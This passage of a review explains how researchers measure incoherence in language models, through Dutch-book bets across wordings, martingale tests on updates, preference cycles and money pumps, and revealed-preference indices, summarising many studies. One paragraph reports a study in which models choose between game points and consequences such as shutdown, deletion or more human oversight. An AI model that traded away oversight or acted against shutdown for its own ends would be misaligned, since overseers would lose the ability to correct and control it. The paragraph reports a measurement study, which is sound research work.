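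Extreme answers can pass most consistency checks without reflecting any knowledge. When a model gives such answers, a bettor who bets across two wordings typically earns either nothing, because the model gives 100% under both, or the maximum of 0.5, because it switches from 100% to 0%.

The larger Qwen model's failures fit this description. On negations and paraphrases about capital cities and people's ages, the median profit against it was 0.000. The median was 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. Profits that close to 0.5 require extreme answers, so the model was confident even where it contradicted itself. Dragonevskiy's explanation is that it didn't know these facts. If so, it gave confident, conflicting answers when it should have given probabilities nearer 50%.

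The fall in within-format profit between the smallest Qwen model and the larger two is therefore poor evidence that larger models are more coherent in any useful sense. SmolLM3's confidence, by contrast, was 0.34 to 0.48 higher on real subjects than on invented ones, as one would hope. Dragonevskiy suspects that Qwen's training recipe caused the difference, but one model from outside the family isn't enough to establish that. A simple precaution is to report confidence alongside guaranteed profit and to include invented subjects on which near-certainty can't be justified.

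### Why a perfect text predictor is exploitable

Language models first learn by predicting text. Dragonevskiy argues that this training can cause a model to give different answers to different wordings of the same question. His proof uses a world with two authors.

Suppose half of all writing about a disputed painting comes from a critic who always says it is a genuine Vermeer, and half from a critic who always says it is a fake. The believer writes formally 80% of the time and the sceptic 20% of the time, and both write casually otherwise. A perfect text predictor receives a formal question about the painting and has to predict the answer that would follow it in this writing.

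By Bayes' rule, the probability that the believer is writing, given a formal style, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The predictor therefore gives an 80% chance that the text will call the painting genuine, but only 20% after a casual question. If a researcher reads these figures as the model's probabilities that the painting is genuine, a bettor can buy a ticket at 20 cents, sell one at 80 cents and keep 60 cents, or 0.30 per unit staked, whether or not Vermeer painted it.

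In general, suppose the believer uses the formal style with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the sceptic uses the casual style with the same probability, where ρ measures how strongly style predicts opinion. The two prices are then (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, so a bettor who buys one full ticket at the lower price and sells one at the higher price earns ρ. If style does not predict opinion, ρ and the profit are both zero.

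The predictor is perfectly coherent within each style, giving 80% to "genuine" and 20% to "fake" in one and the reverse in the other. Its predictions of the text are already the best possible, so neither more data nor a larger model would remove the difference between styles. Training scores each prediction only in its own context, without comparing the probabilities given to the same claim in two contexts.

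Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor has done nothing irrational, because style is evidence about who is writing and ignoring it would make the predictions worse. But he argues that the situation changes when people use the model to get answers. A user who chooses a formal or casual format, or Russian over English, isn't a random draw from the two critics. The user's choice isn't evidence about who painted the picture, so it shouldn't affect the price. In this example, a model that imitates its training text faithfully can't also give the same probability in every format.

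The reply is convincing for formats that a researcher picks arbitrarily, but weaker when the wording might contain useful information. Someone who asks whether a ferry is "still cancelled" probably knows that it was cancelled earlier, and a good forecaster would take that into account. Dragonevskiy limits the requirement to wordings that the model's deployer has declared equivalent. A careless declaration would penalise a model for using real evidence.

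The proof also applies only to a model that has learned just to predict text, whereas all four models Dragonevskiy measured had further training to follow instructions. He says that scale and data can't close the gap and only a training term comparing contexts can. But in principle, training that scores answers against the truth could close it too, because the best answer to "Is it genuine?" is the same in both styles when style carries no information about the painting. He acknowledges that finding a pattern that matches the theorem doesn't test it. A direct test would be to train models on texts with different values of ρ and check whether the price gaps changed as the theorem predicts.

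### Today's price and tomorrow's

A bettor can also trade at two different times. Suppose a model gives a party a 75% chance of winning an election, and gives the party's candidate equal chances of doing well or badly in tomorrow's debate. The model raises its forecast to 80% if researchers tell it that the candidate did well, and lowers it to 20% if they tell it that the candidate did badly. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the model's probabilities for the debate, is 50%. If the model should expect its forecast tomorrow to average 50%, it has no good reason to forecast 75% today.

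A model's probability today should equal the expected value of its probability tomorrow. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Forecasts can still change a lot when news arrives, but the model shouldn't expect them to rise or fall on average. The ExpEvidence check is closely related, but it uses the conditional probabilities a model states in advance, while this rule uses the probabilities the model gives after the news.

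Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, work out how much a bettor can make from a breach. Their three trades follow a construction by the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis. Suppose the model in the election example starts with 100 dollars:

1. Today, the bettor sells the model 80 tickets on the party at 75 cents each. The model pays 60 dollars.
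2. Also today, the bettor buys a contract from the model that will pay the value of 80 tickets at tomorrow's price. The model expects that price to be 50 cents, so it charges 40 dollars. It now has 80 dollars.
3. Tomorrow, the bettor collects on the contract and spends the proceeds on buying 80 tickets from the model. If the price is 80 cents, the model pays out 64 dollars and gets 64 back. If the price is 20 cents, it pays out 16 and gets 16 back.

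The model has now bought 80 tickets and sold 80, so their payouts cancel no matter who wins. It has 80 dollars left, a loss of 20%. Each trade was at a price that was fair by its forecast at the time. If today's forecast had been below the expected value of tomorrow's, the bettor would have made the same trades using tickets that pay if the party loses.

The bettor has to know how the model will respond to each possible piece of news, but not which news will arrive. A researcher can find out these responses by giving the model each possible piece of news in a separate session.

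The stake of 80 tickets comes from a limit on the bettor. Reason and colleagues require the model's cash to cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold, without counting the tickets it holds. If D is the gap between today's price and the expected price tomorrow, and the bettor trades α tickets per dollar of the model's starting wealth, the model has 1 − αD left after the first two trades. The cash must cover a possible payment of α, so α can be at most 1/(1 + D). The sure loss is αD, which gives

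maximum sure loss = D / (1 + D)

In the example, the gap D is 0.25, so the loss is 0.25/1.25, or 20% of initial wealth. A gap of 10 percentage points would cost 9.1%, and the largest possible gap would cost 50%. These figures are fractions of initial wealth, so they can't be compared directly with profits per unit staked.

For a question with more than two answers, D is the total variation distance between today's forecast and the average of tomorrow's forecasts. This is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of answers. If a model's probabilities for three candidates are 50%, 30% and 20% today, and its forecasts for tomorrow average 40%, 30% and 30%, then D is 0.10.

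Reason and colleagues also prove that no other set of trades does better under the same limit. Let L be the sure loss as a fraction of wealth. Every trade is fair by the model's valuation at the time, so the loss can come only from the difference between the two valuations. It can't exceed D times the range of possible payoffs from the tickets traded today. The cash requirement limits that range to 1 − L, so L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D).

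Their experiments used statistical models and neural networks for tables of data, not chatbots, but they show that a method with less coherent updates can still make more accurate predictions. A version of TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, was the most accurate method on seven of eight datasets. Yet on all five classification datasets, TabPFN's updates were at least ten times as incoherent as those of a generally less accurate method. The researchers measured incoherence here as the ratio of how far updates shift the forecast on average to how much individual updates vary, because they couldn't estimate D without bias from a limited number of updates.

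Incoherent updates also affected decisions. The researchers used eight approximate models to choose which data to collect next, applying two formulas that always agree for a coherent model. The formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. The harm from a wrong choice depended on the model's accuracy and was unrelated to its measured incoherence.

### Tests on language models

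*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) was an early test of the rule on language models. It describes a drug company halfway through a trial with 100 patients. The company gives a model the first 50 results and has it generate the other 50. The generated results contain no new information, so the predicted recovery rate may rise or fall after any one set of them, but its average over many sets should equal the original prediction. If the average differs, the model has treated its own generated results as evidence.

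In the main experiment, Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 flips of a coin that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, had them generate more flips, and compared the results with those of a standard Bayesian model. Over 25 generated flips, most of the language models stayed within the range expected from the Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, they fell outside it more often. The failures were clearer for numbers drawn from a bell curve and for patient records written in words. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3 model, possibly because the later models were trained to follow instructions. All of these models are now several generations old.

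Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to write a long list of answers to one question, drawing each at random from its own probabilities, and calculated those probabilities from the tokens before each answer. They also told the model to draw each answer independently of the earlier ones, so a systematic change in those probabilities violated the instructions.

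The probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, drifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. Neither this study nor Falck and colleagues' calculated how much a bettor could profit from the drift, but the formula above gives a rough idea. If the probabilities moved by an average total variation distance of 0.15 between the first and tenth answers, a bettor could take up to 13% of the model's wealth.

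Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. First, they asked the question several times in the usual manner and put the resulting "seed" answers at the start of the list. Second, they had the model generate many lists, then fine-tuned it to move its probabilities for early answers towards its average probabilities for later ones. This training didn't require the correct answers. It greatly reduced drift in Llama and OLMo-3-7B, including on two sets of questions that weren't used in training. Combining fine-tuning with seeds worked best.

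The table shows Llama's results on a set of commonsense questions. A lower calibration error is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| List without seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| List with five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78.0% | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 |

Asking for a list without seeds lowered the model's accuracy by 28 percentage points, so this unusual and difficult instruction may have caused some of the original drift. Adding five seeds reduced the drift and restored the accuracy, but made calibration worse. Fine-tuning with five seeds gave the best calibration here, but one seed did better than five on a set of general-knowledge questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale rule is necessary for sound Bayesian reasoning but doesn't guarantee calibration, since their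 training makes a model's probabilities more stable whether or not they are correct.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's starting probability predicts how its forecast changes as it reasons, which it shouldn't under the martingale rule. A second model read the reasoning of six models and estimated their confidence as it changed. With a score of 0.1, the average change is six points higher for forecasts that start at 80% than for those that start at 20%.

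The scores were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. They averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for debates about values, so the gap between questions with high and low starting probabilities tended to widen as the reasoning went on. Random errors in reading the starting probability would lower the score, so they are unlikely to explain the result. A bettor who used this pattern would profit on average but could lose on any particular question, so it isn't a Dutch book.

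On the forecasting questions, setups with larger violations of the rule also had worse Brier scores. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and He and colleagues didn't systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, which are now standard. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models answering without reasoning updated inaccurately on evidence, even where a simple formula gave the correct answer. This held for newer releases and across model families.

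## Testing pairwise choices for preference cycles

A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a preference cycle, and a bettor can run a money pump against it. Researchers look for these cycles by having the model choose between two options at a time. The test works for questions of taste and morals as well as money. The main difficulty is that a model may choose A over B in one session and B over A in the next, and the results depend on how researchers treat that variation.

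### The procedure

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four subjects, with 50 options in each. The models had to pick the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs. For every pair, the researchers:

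1. showed the options in both orders, since many models favour whichever comes first
2. used four different wordings
3. labelled the options with random letters, in case a model favoured a particular letter
4. repeated each version of the question, and discarded any answer that didn't name one of the two options.

For every pair of options A and B, this gives the share of answers in which the model chose A. The researchers can then examine all 19,600 groups of three options.

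Asking about every pair becomes impractical with longer lists. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, which make 124,750 pairs. They first asked the model about a random selection of pairs and estimated how much it valued each outcome. They then focused on pairs with similar estimated values and on outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons.

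### Majority cycles and strong stochastic transitivity

When a model's answers vary, researchers can say that it prefers A to B if it chooses A at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A majority cycle breaks this condition. For example, a model might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time.

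Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition than having no majority cycles. If the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Suppose it chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60%, and A over C 70%. There is no majority cycle, because the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority in every pair. But the strong condition requires the model to choose A over C at least 90% of the time, so the choices violate it by 20 percentage points.

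The strong condition makes sense if the model has a single ranking and its mistakes are random. For example, each option might have a fixed score, and the model might add random noise to both scores in each comparison and pick the option with the higher total. A's score is further above C's than above B's, so noise should reverse the choice between A and C less often than the choice between A and B.

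This reasoning assumes that every option gets the same amount of noise. If C's noise is much larger than the others', a model with a single ranking could choose A over B 88% of the time, B over C 57% of the time and A over C only 63% of the time. A violation of the strong condition therefore rules out a single ranking only if the noise is equal, whereas a majority cycle rules one out even if the noise is unequal, as long as it is independent and bell-shaped.

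### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They estimated how often a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models produced cycles much less often, and the largest did so less than 1% of the time. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are cycles.

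They also fitted a utility function, giving each outcome an average value and its own amount of noise. They used it to predict which option the model would usually choose in comparisons left out of the fitting. The predictions became more accurate as models grew. The researchers concluded that larger models have increasingly coherent values.

Cycles may have fallen partly because larger models were also more decisive, since Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles in sampled choices. Suppose a model has the ranking A, B, C and follows it 70% of the time for neighbouring options and 85% of the time for A and C. Three single answers will form a cycle about 15% of the time. If those figures rise to 95% and 99.7%, the cycle rate falls to 0.5%, although the model's ranking hasn't changed. The fitted utility function is better evidence of an improved ranking because it predicts the usual choice in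 each pair, which random variation affects less.

The choice of outcomes also affects how often cycles appear. If a list includes both kayaks and asteroid impacts, many comparisons are easy, and three options are unlikely to form a cycle when one is obviously the worst.

The estimated values were fairly stable when the researchers changed the prompt. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the values correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings and labels, and prompts filled with unrelated software code. But even when the values of hundreds of outcomes correlate strongly, many outcomes with similar values can still swap places in the ranking.

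### Inconsistencies that one noisy ranking can't explain

Chawla and colleagues tested whether random noise could explain the inconsistency. They ranked the options by how often each won and measured the average breach of strong stochastic transitivity across all groups of three. They then simulated a chooser with a single ranking, whose chance of picking one option over another depended only on the gap between the two options' scores. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, with the same number of answers as in the real data, to see how large a breach chance alone would produce.

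The real breaches were larger in nearly every case, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so combining prompts hadn't created the inconsistency. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

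The breaches varied greatly in size. With wording and order fixed, the typical excess over chance ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. Both were statistically significant, but 0.02 points is far too small to matter in practice.

These results conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to. A model can violate the strong condition often and still have very few cycles. The utility function in *Utility Engineering* also lets the noise differ between outcomes, so it can produce violations that the simulated chooser can't. Chawla and colleagues ruled out a narrower model, which has a single ranking and equal noise for all outcomes.

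To explain the inconsistent choices, the researchers propose that a model contains several rankings and draws one at random for each answer. They fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings and tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. It usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest improvements for half-lives and moral dilemmas. The rankings can reflect confusion as well as competing values. For example, Denver, which is actually 19th of 50 cities by population, came 41st in DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ranking but third in two others.

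Several rankings can't fully explain the excess breach, however. The method found only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, yet its excess breach was 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 for GPT-OSS-20B, which seemed to have about four rankings. In tests on artificial data, the method was reliable for up to four rankings but less so for five, so estimates close to five are doubtful. The researchers also had no independent evidence that the rankings exist, such as from the models' reasoning or internal activity.

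### A cycle made from three consistent rankings

Suppose a model picks one of three rankings with equal probability at the start of each session and uses it until the session ends. The table shows what it would choose.

| Ranking for the session | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Most common choice | A (2 of 3) | B (2 of 3) | C (2 of 3) |

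The choices within each session are consistent, but the majority choices across sessions form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785, and the mathematician Kenneth May extended it in 1954 to choices that vary at random.

Whether a bettor can exploit the model depends on access to fresh sessions. Suppose the model manages an account that holds A, and it will pay a 1 dollar fee to swap any option for one it ranks higher. If the bettor has only one session and the model ranks the options B, C, A from best to worst, the bettor can get it to swap A for C and then C for B. The model now holds its top-ranked option and refuses every further swap. It has paid 2 dollars, but each swap gave it a higher-ranked option for a fee it accepts, so this isn't a money pump.

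A bettor who can open new sessions will do better. The bettor offers C for A, which the model accepts in two thirds of sessions. If the model refuses, the bettor opens another session, so the swap takes 1.5 sessions on average. The bettor then trades B for C and A for B in the same way. After an average of 4.5 sessions, the account holds A again and has lost 3 dollars. No fixed number of sessions guarantees this, because the model could keep drawing rankings that lead it to refuse the swap. But the bettor loses no money when the model refuses, so with unlimited sessions the bettor is sure to win eventually.

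A bettor with many fresh sessions can profit from any variation between them, even without a majority cycle, though a cycle makes this faster. If a model is equally likely to rank A above B or B above A, the bettor can swap the two back and forth and earn an average of 50 cents per offer, compared with 67 cents in the example above. A model that has a single ranking but chooses against it 10% of the time would still lose about 18 cents per offer. Counting majority cycles therefore underestimates how much such a bettor could exploit a model.

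The assumption that a model keeps the same ranking throughout a session may be wrong. Chawla and colleagues asked each question separately, so their data can't show whether a model's ranking would also change during a conversation.

A simple sum can test whether any mixture of rankings could explain a set of choices. No ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A all at once, so each ranking agrees with at most two of the three. In any mixture, the shares choosing A over B, B over C and C over A therefore add up to at most 200%. The shares in the example add up to exactly 200%. A model that chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 40% of the time would have no majority cycle, but no mixture of rankings could explain its choices because the shares add up to 220%.

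*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied both this limit and weak stochastic transitivity to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. It used gambles that psychologists had designed to lead people into preference cycles, in which each option offers a slightly better chance of winning a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Across 300 combinations of model, gambles and question format, it found substantial evidence for only 11 violations, all in versions trained to chat or follow instructions. This is weaker evidence of coherence than it looks, because a model that chose at random would pick each option in a pair half the time and so satisfy both conditions. A model that always picked the first option would also satisfy them, because the researchers combined the results from both orders.

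### Varying one consideration in steps

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers the improved version to A but prefers B to the improved version, the three choices form a cycle.

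The researchers took statements from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a ladder by writing three weaker and three stronger versions, changing one important feature at a time. For example, a ladder might describe treatments for a disease, from one that barely helps to a complete cure. After people revised some of the ladders and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked that each step was a clear improvement, 100 ladders remained.

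The researchers compared all seven versions with each of 30 other statements, asking the model to choose 20 times per comparison, 10 times in each order. This gave 3,000 sequences of seven results for each model. A sequence passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows pass rates for models tested with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
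|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average across all 16 setups was 59.5%. The models mostly understood the ladders, since they picked the better of two versions at least 90% of the time in direct comparisons. Reasoning helped in every case except GLM-4.5.

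Larger models were not consistently more coherent. GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4's score with reasoning. However, three sizes from one family are a small sample. Developers also often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which Ajayi and colleagues suggest may make the small models more coherent.

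The pass rates exaggerate the difference from earlier results. A model breaches strong stochastic transitivity if it prefers the better of two versions in a direct comparison but chooses it less often than the worse version against another statement. The breach is a majority cycle only if the model chooses the worse version over that statement more than 50% of the time and the better version less than 50% of the time. Each sequence also contains 21 pairs of versions, and one bad pair is enough to fail it. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning failed about 20% of its sequences, but this could happen with breaches in as few as 1% of the groups of three (two versions and the other statement).

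Other features of the test make some models look better or worse than they should. A model that never chooses any version on the ladder has a flat sequence, which passes. This probably helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average results barely changed from the worst versions to the best. With reasoning, only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically clear upward trend, the lowest share of any setup. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, even though its sequences were among the closest to a steady rise. The researchers calculated its results from its token probabilities, so even a tiny fall could make a sequence fail.

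The results also varied with the subject. Without reasoning, models passed an average of 68% of sequences about life and species but only 38% of those about personal freedom. With reasoning, the averages were 89% and 39%, although the models tested with and without reasoning weren't exactly the same.

### Position and irrelevant options

Choices about money can be much more consistent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described only by expected return and risk. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. When a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, the researchers checked whether it also preferred A to C.

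The paper reports scores between 95.7% and 100%, although its table of results also lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 85.7%. The score is the percentage of groups of three choices that didn't form a cycle. It leaves out groups in which the first two choices already make a cycle impossible, so random choices would score 50%. A score of 95.7% means that 4.3% of the remaining groups formed a cycle, which isn't directly comparable with the rate of under 1% in *Utility Engineering*. With a slightly different prompt, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 98.6% to 89.0%.

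The same models were very sensitive to where an option appeared. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, nine of the 12 models typically put more than 95% probability on one label, whereas an unbiased model would have put 50% on each. Position also decided some choices between different portfolios. The seven open-weight models never picked the same position in both orders when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. They did so 14% of the time when they had to trade return against risk, and 42% of the time when the researchers had designed the portfolios to be about equally attractive.

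Buchanan and Foster average over both orders to remove the effect of position before they test for cycles. This is reasonable for finding out what a model prefers, but a bettor can choose the order. Suppose a model holds A and always picks whichever of A and B is listed first. The bettor lists B first, so the model trades A for B, then lists A first, so the model trades back. If the bettor charges a small fee for each trade, the model loses money on just two options, without any cycle among three.

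The position effect became stronger in all four models that were asked to explain their choice first, and in one of them it also changed direction.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk also changed how the models chose between the original two. The ratio between the probabilities of choosing those two should have stayed the same, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds, enough to turn an 80% chance of choosing A over B into either 92% or 57%. The model would still choose A more often than B in both cases, so a model can do badly on this test and still have a stable ranking. The change matters most to a bettor when the model is close to indifferent, because an added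 option could then reverse its preference.

### Reasoning and expected value

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on four axioms that together imply that a chooser maximises expected utility. Transitivity rules out preference cycles, and completeness requires that the chooser can compare any two options. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change. Independence requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't. Prompting or altering the models to express emotions such as fear made them satisfy the axioms slightly less often.

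When the models reasoned about gambles, they tended to calculate each gamble's expected value and choose the one with the higher value. A model that does this correctly can't have a preference cycle, because if A's value is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. The improvement may therefore depend on having a formula to apply. That would fit Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped little on questions about personal freedom, which have no such formula.

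### Averages that hide inconsistent choices

Averaging consistent choices produced a cycle in the example of the three rankings, but averaging choices that contain cycles can also produce a consistent ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two short stories described the worse moral violation. The stories covered seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and not causing physical harm. Each model judged six sets of stories in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

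In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles, far more than chance would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and 21 coin tosses would give a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But only 8 sets followed a ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair, and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings.

The rankings were also unstable. Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the cycles found in its place, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation with the stories in one order and as the second least serious with the order reversed.

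When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a clear ranking that also fitted a mixture of rankings. The four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets it came from. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that the models shared a stable moral ranking, but a user who asked in one particular order could get quite different answers. These models answered without reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

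Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for a different kind of coherence. They told eight models to score as many points as possible in a game. In five versions of the game, the choice worth the most points came with a consequence such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight. In a sixth, a choice worth fewer points gave the model free time. They varied how severe or generous each consequence was and checked whether the models' choices changed systematically. According to their abstract, only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

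A model can be coherent without making a trade-off. If it always takes the most points, whatever the consequence, it is following its instructions, and its ranking is consistent, so no bettor could build a money pump from its answers. The erratic changes in other combinations are better evidence of inconsistency, but the study didn't compare the consequences with one another, so it couldn't detect cycles among them.

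### What a cycle is worth

Counting cycles gives each one equal weight, regardless of how much a bettor could profit from it. Suppose one model's preferences form a cycle among three mugs, and it would pay at most 1 cent for each swap. Another model has a cycle among three job offers and would pay up to 1,000 dollars per swap. Each model has one cycle, but a bettor could take 3 cents from the first and 3,000 dollars from the second on each trip through the cycle.

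To value a cycle, a researcher has to raise the fee for each swap until the model refuses. If the highest fees it accepts for three swaps are 20, 5 and 10 dollars, the bettor can make up to 35 dollars per round. The share of answers in favour of an option doesn't show how much the model would pay for it, because a model might choose 10.01 dollars over 10 dollars every time, even though the difference is worth only a cent.

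The proportion of cycles can be a poor guide to how much a model could lose. Options of nearly equal value are the most likely to form cycles, and those cycles are usually worth the least to a bettor. But a bettor can exploit a single valuable cycle repeatedly, so a model with cycles in less than 1% of cases could still lose a great deal of money.

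## Putting a money value on inconsistent spending and pricing

A bettor can't tell from a preference cycle alone how much a model would pay for each swap. Spending decisions are more informative because every good has a price. In the standard experiment, a researcher gives the model an income to divide between two goods and repeats the task at different prices. Economists have long used such purchases to test whether a shopper is consistent and to work out how much a trader could make from one who isn't.

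### An inconsistent shopper

Suppose a model has 9 dollars a day to spend on coffee and tea. On Monday, a bag of coffee costs 2 dollars and a bag of tea costs 1 dollar. The model buys 4 bags of coffee and 1 of tea. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and it buys 1 bag of coffee and 4 of tea. The table shows what each basket costs on each day.

| | Monday's basket (4 coffees, 1 tea) | Tuesday's basket (1 coffee, 4 teas) |
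|---|---|---|
| Monday's prices (2, 1) | 9 dollars | 6 dollars |
| Tuesday's prices (1, 2) | 6 dollars | 9 dollars |

On Monday the model could have bought Tuesday's basket and kept 3 dollars, so its purchase reveals a preference for Monday's basket. On Tuesday its purchase revealed the opposite preference, because it could have bought Monday's basket and kept 3 dollars.

Economists say that a purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over every other basket the buyer could afford. The preference is strict if the other basket would have cost less than the buyer spent. Purchases violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if a chain of these preferences leads from one basket to a second, but the purchase of the second reveals a strict preference for it over the first. The coffee and tea purchases violate GARP with a one-step chain, and longer chains work like the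 cycles in pairwise choices.

Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains them, meaning that every chosen basket has the highest utility the buyer could afford. The function must give more utility to larger baskets, because otherwise a function that gave every basket the same utility would explain any purchases.

Andrews sets out the inequalities that connect the two halves of the theorem. The researcher looks for a utility uₜ for each purchase and a positive number λₜ, roughly the utility of an extra dollar at that time, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

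uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at prices t − amount spent at t)

In the example, the bracket is −3 in both directions, so Tuesday's basket must have lower utility than Monday's, and Monday's must have lower utility than Tuesday's. No numbers can satisfy both inequalities, so no utility function explains the purchases.

### Two ways to score the inconsistency

The money pump index, which Federico Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011, measures what a bettor could earn. Suppose the two sets of prices alternate daily. The bettor buys each basket on the day it costs 6 dollars and sells it to the model the next day at the market price of 9 dollars. Over two days the bettor pays 12 dollars and receives 18. The index is the 6 dollar profit divided by the 18 dollars the model spends, or one third.

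For a longer cycle of purchases, the researcher works out how much the model could have saved each time by buying the next basket in the cycle instead. The index is total savings divided by total spending. Because the denominator is the model's own spending, the index isn't comparable with the guaranteed profit per unit staked. To profit, the bettor has to be able to store the goods and count on the old prices returning.

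The critical cost efficiency index measures how far the researcher must relax the test to remove the inconsistency. In the relaxed test, a basket counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. In the example, each rejected basket cost 6 dollars when the buyer spent 9, so the inconsistency disappears once e falls below two thirds, which is therefore the index. An index of 1 normally means full consistency. An index of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks every chosen basket above all those that were more than 5% cheaper.

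The two indices can disagree. Suppose coffee and tea each cost 1 dollar, and the model spends 10 dollars on 10 coffees when it could have bought 10 teas for the same amount. Tea then rises to 2 dollars, and the model spends 20 dollars on 10 teas, although 10 coffees would still have cost only 10 dollars. The money pump index is again one third, because the bettor can make 10 dollars on the 30 spent. But the efficiency index is 1, a perfect score. Because the two options cost the same at the first purchase, even the smallest reduction in e removes that purchase from the comparison and breaks the cycle.

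Andrews proves that exact ties almost never occur if the researcher draws prices at random and the model spends its whole income, so this fault is easy to avoid. But the efficiency index depends on the comparison that is easiest to remove, so a near-tie can still hide a large waste elsewhere in the cycle.

The money pump index has the opposite fault, because a tiny change in what the model buys can change it sharply. If the model had spent its 20 dollars on 0.1 coffees and 9.95 teas, that basket would have cost 10.05 dollars at the earlier prices, just over the 10 dollars the model spent then. The purchases would then satisfy GARP, and the index would fall from one third to zero.

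### Too many cycles to count

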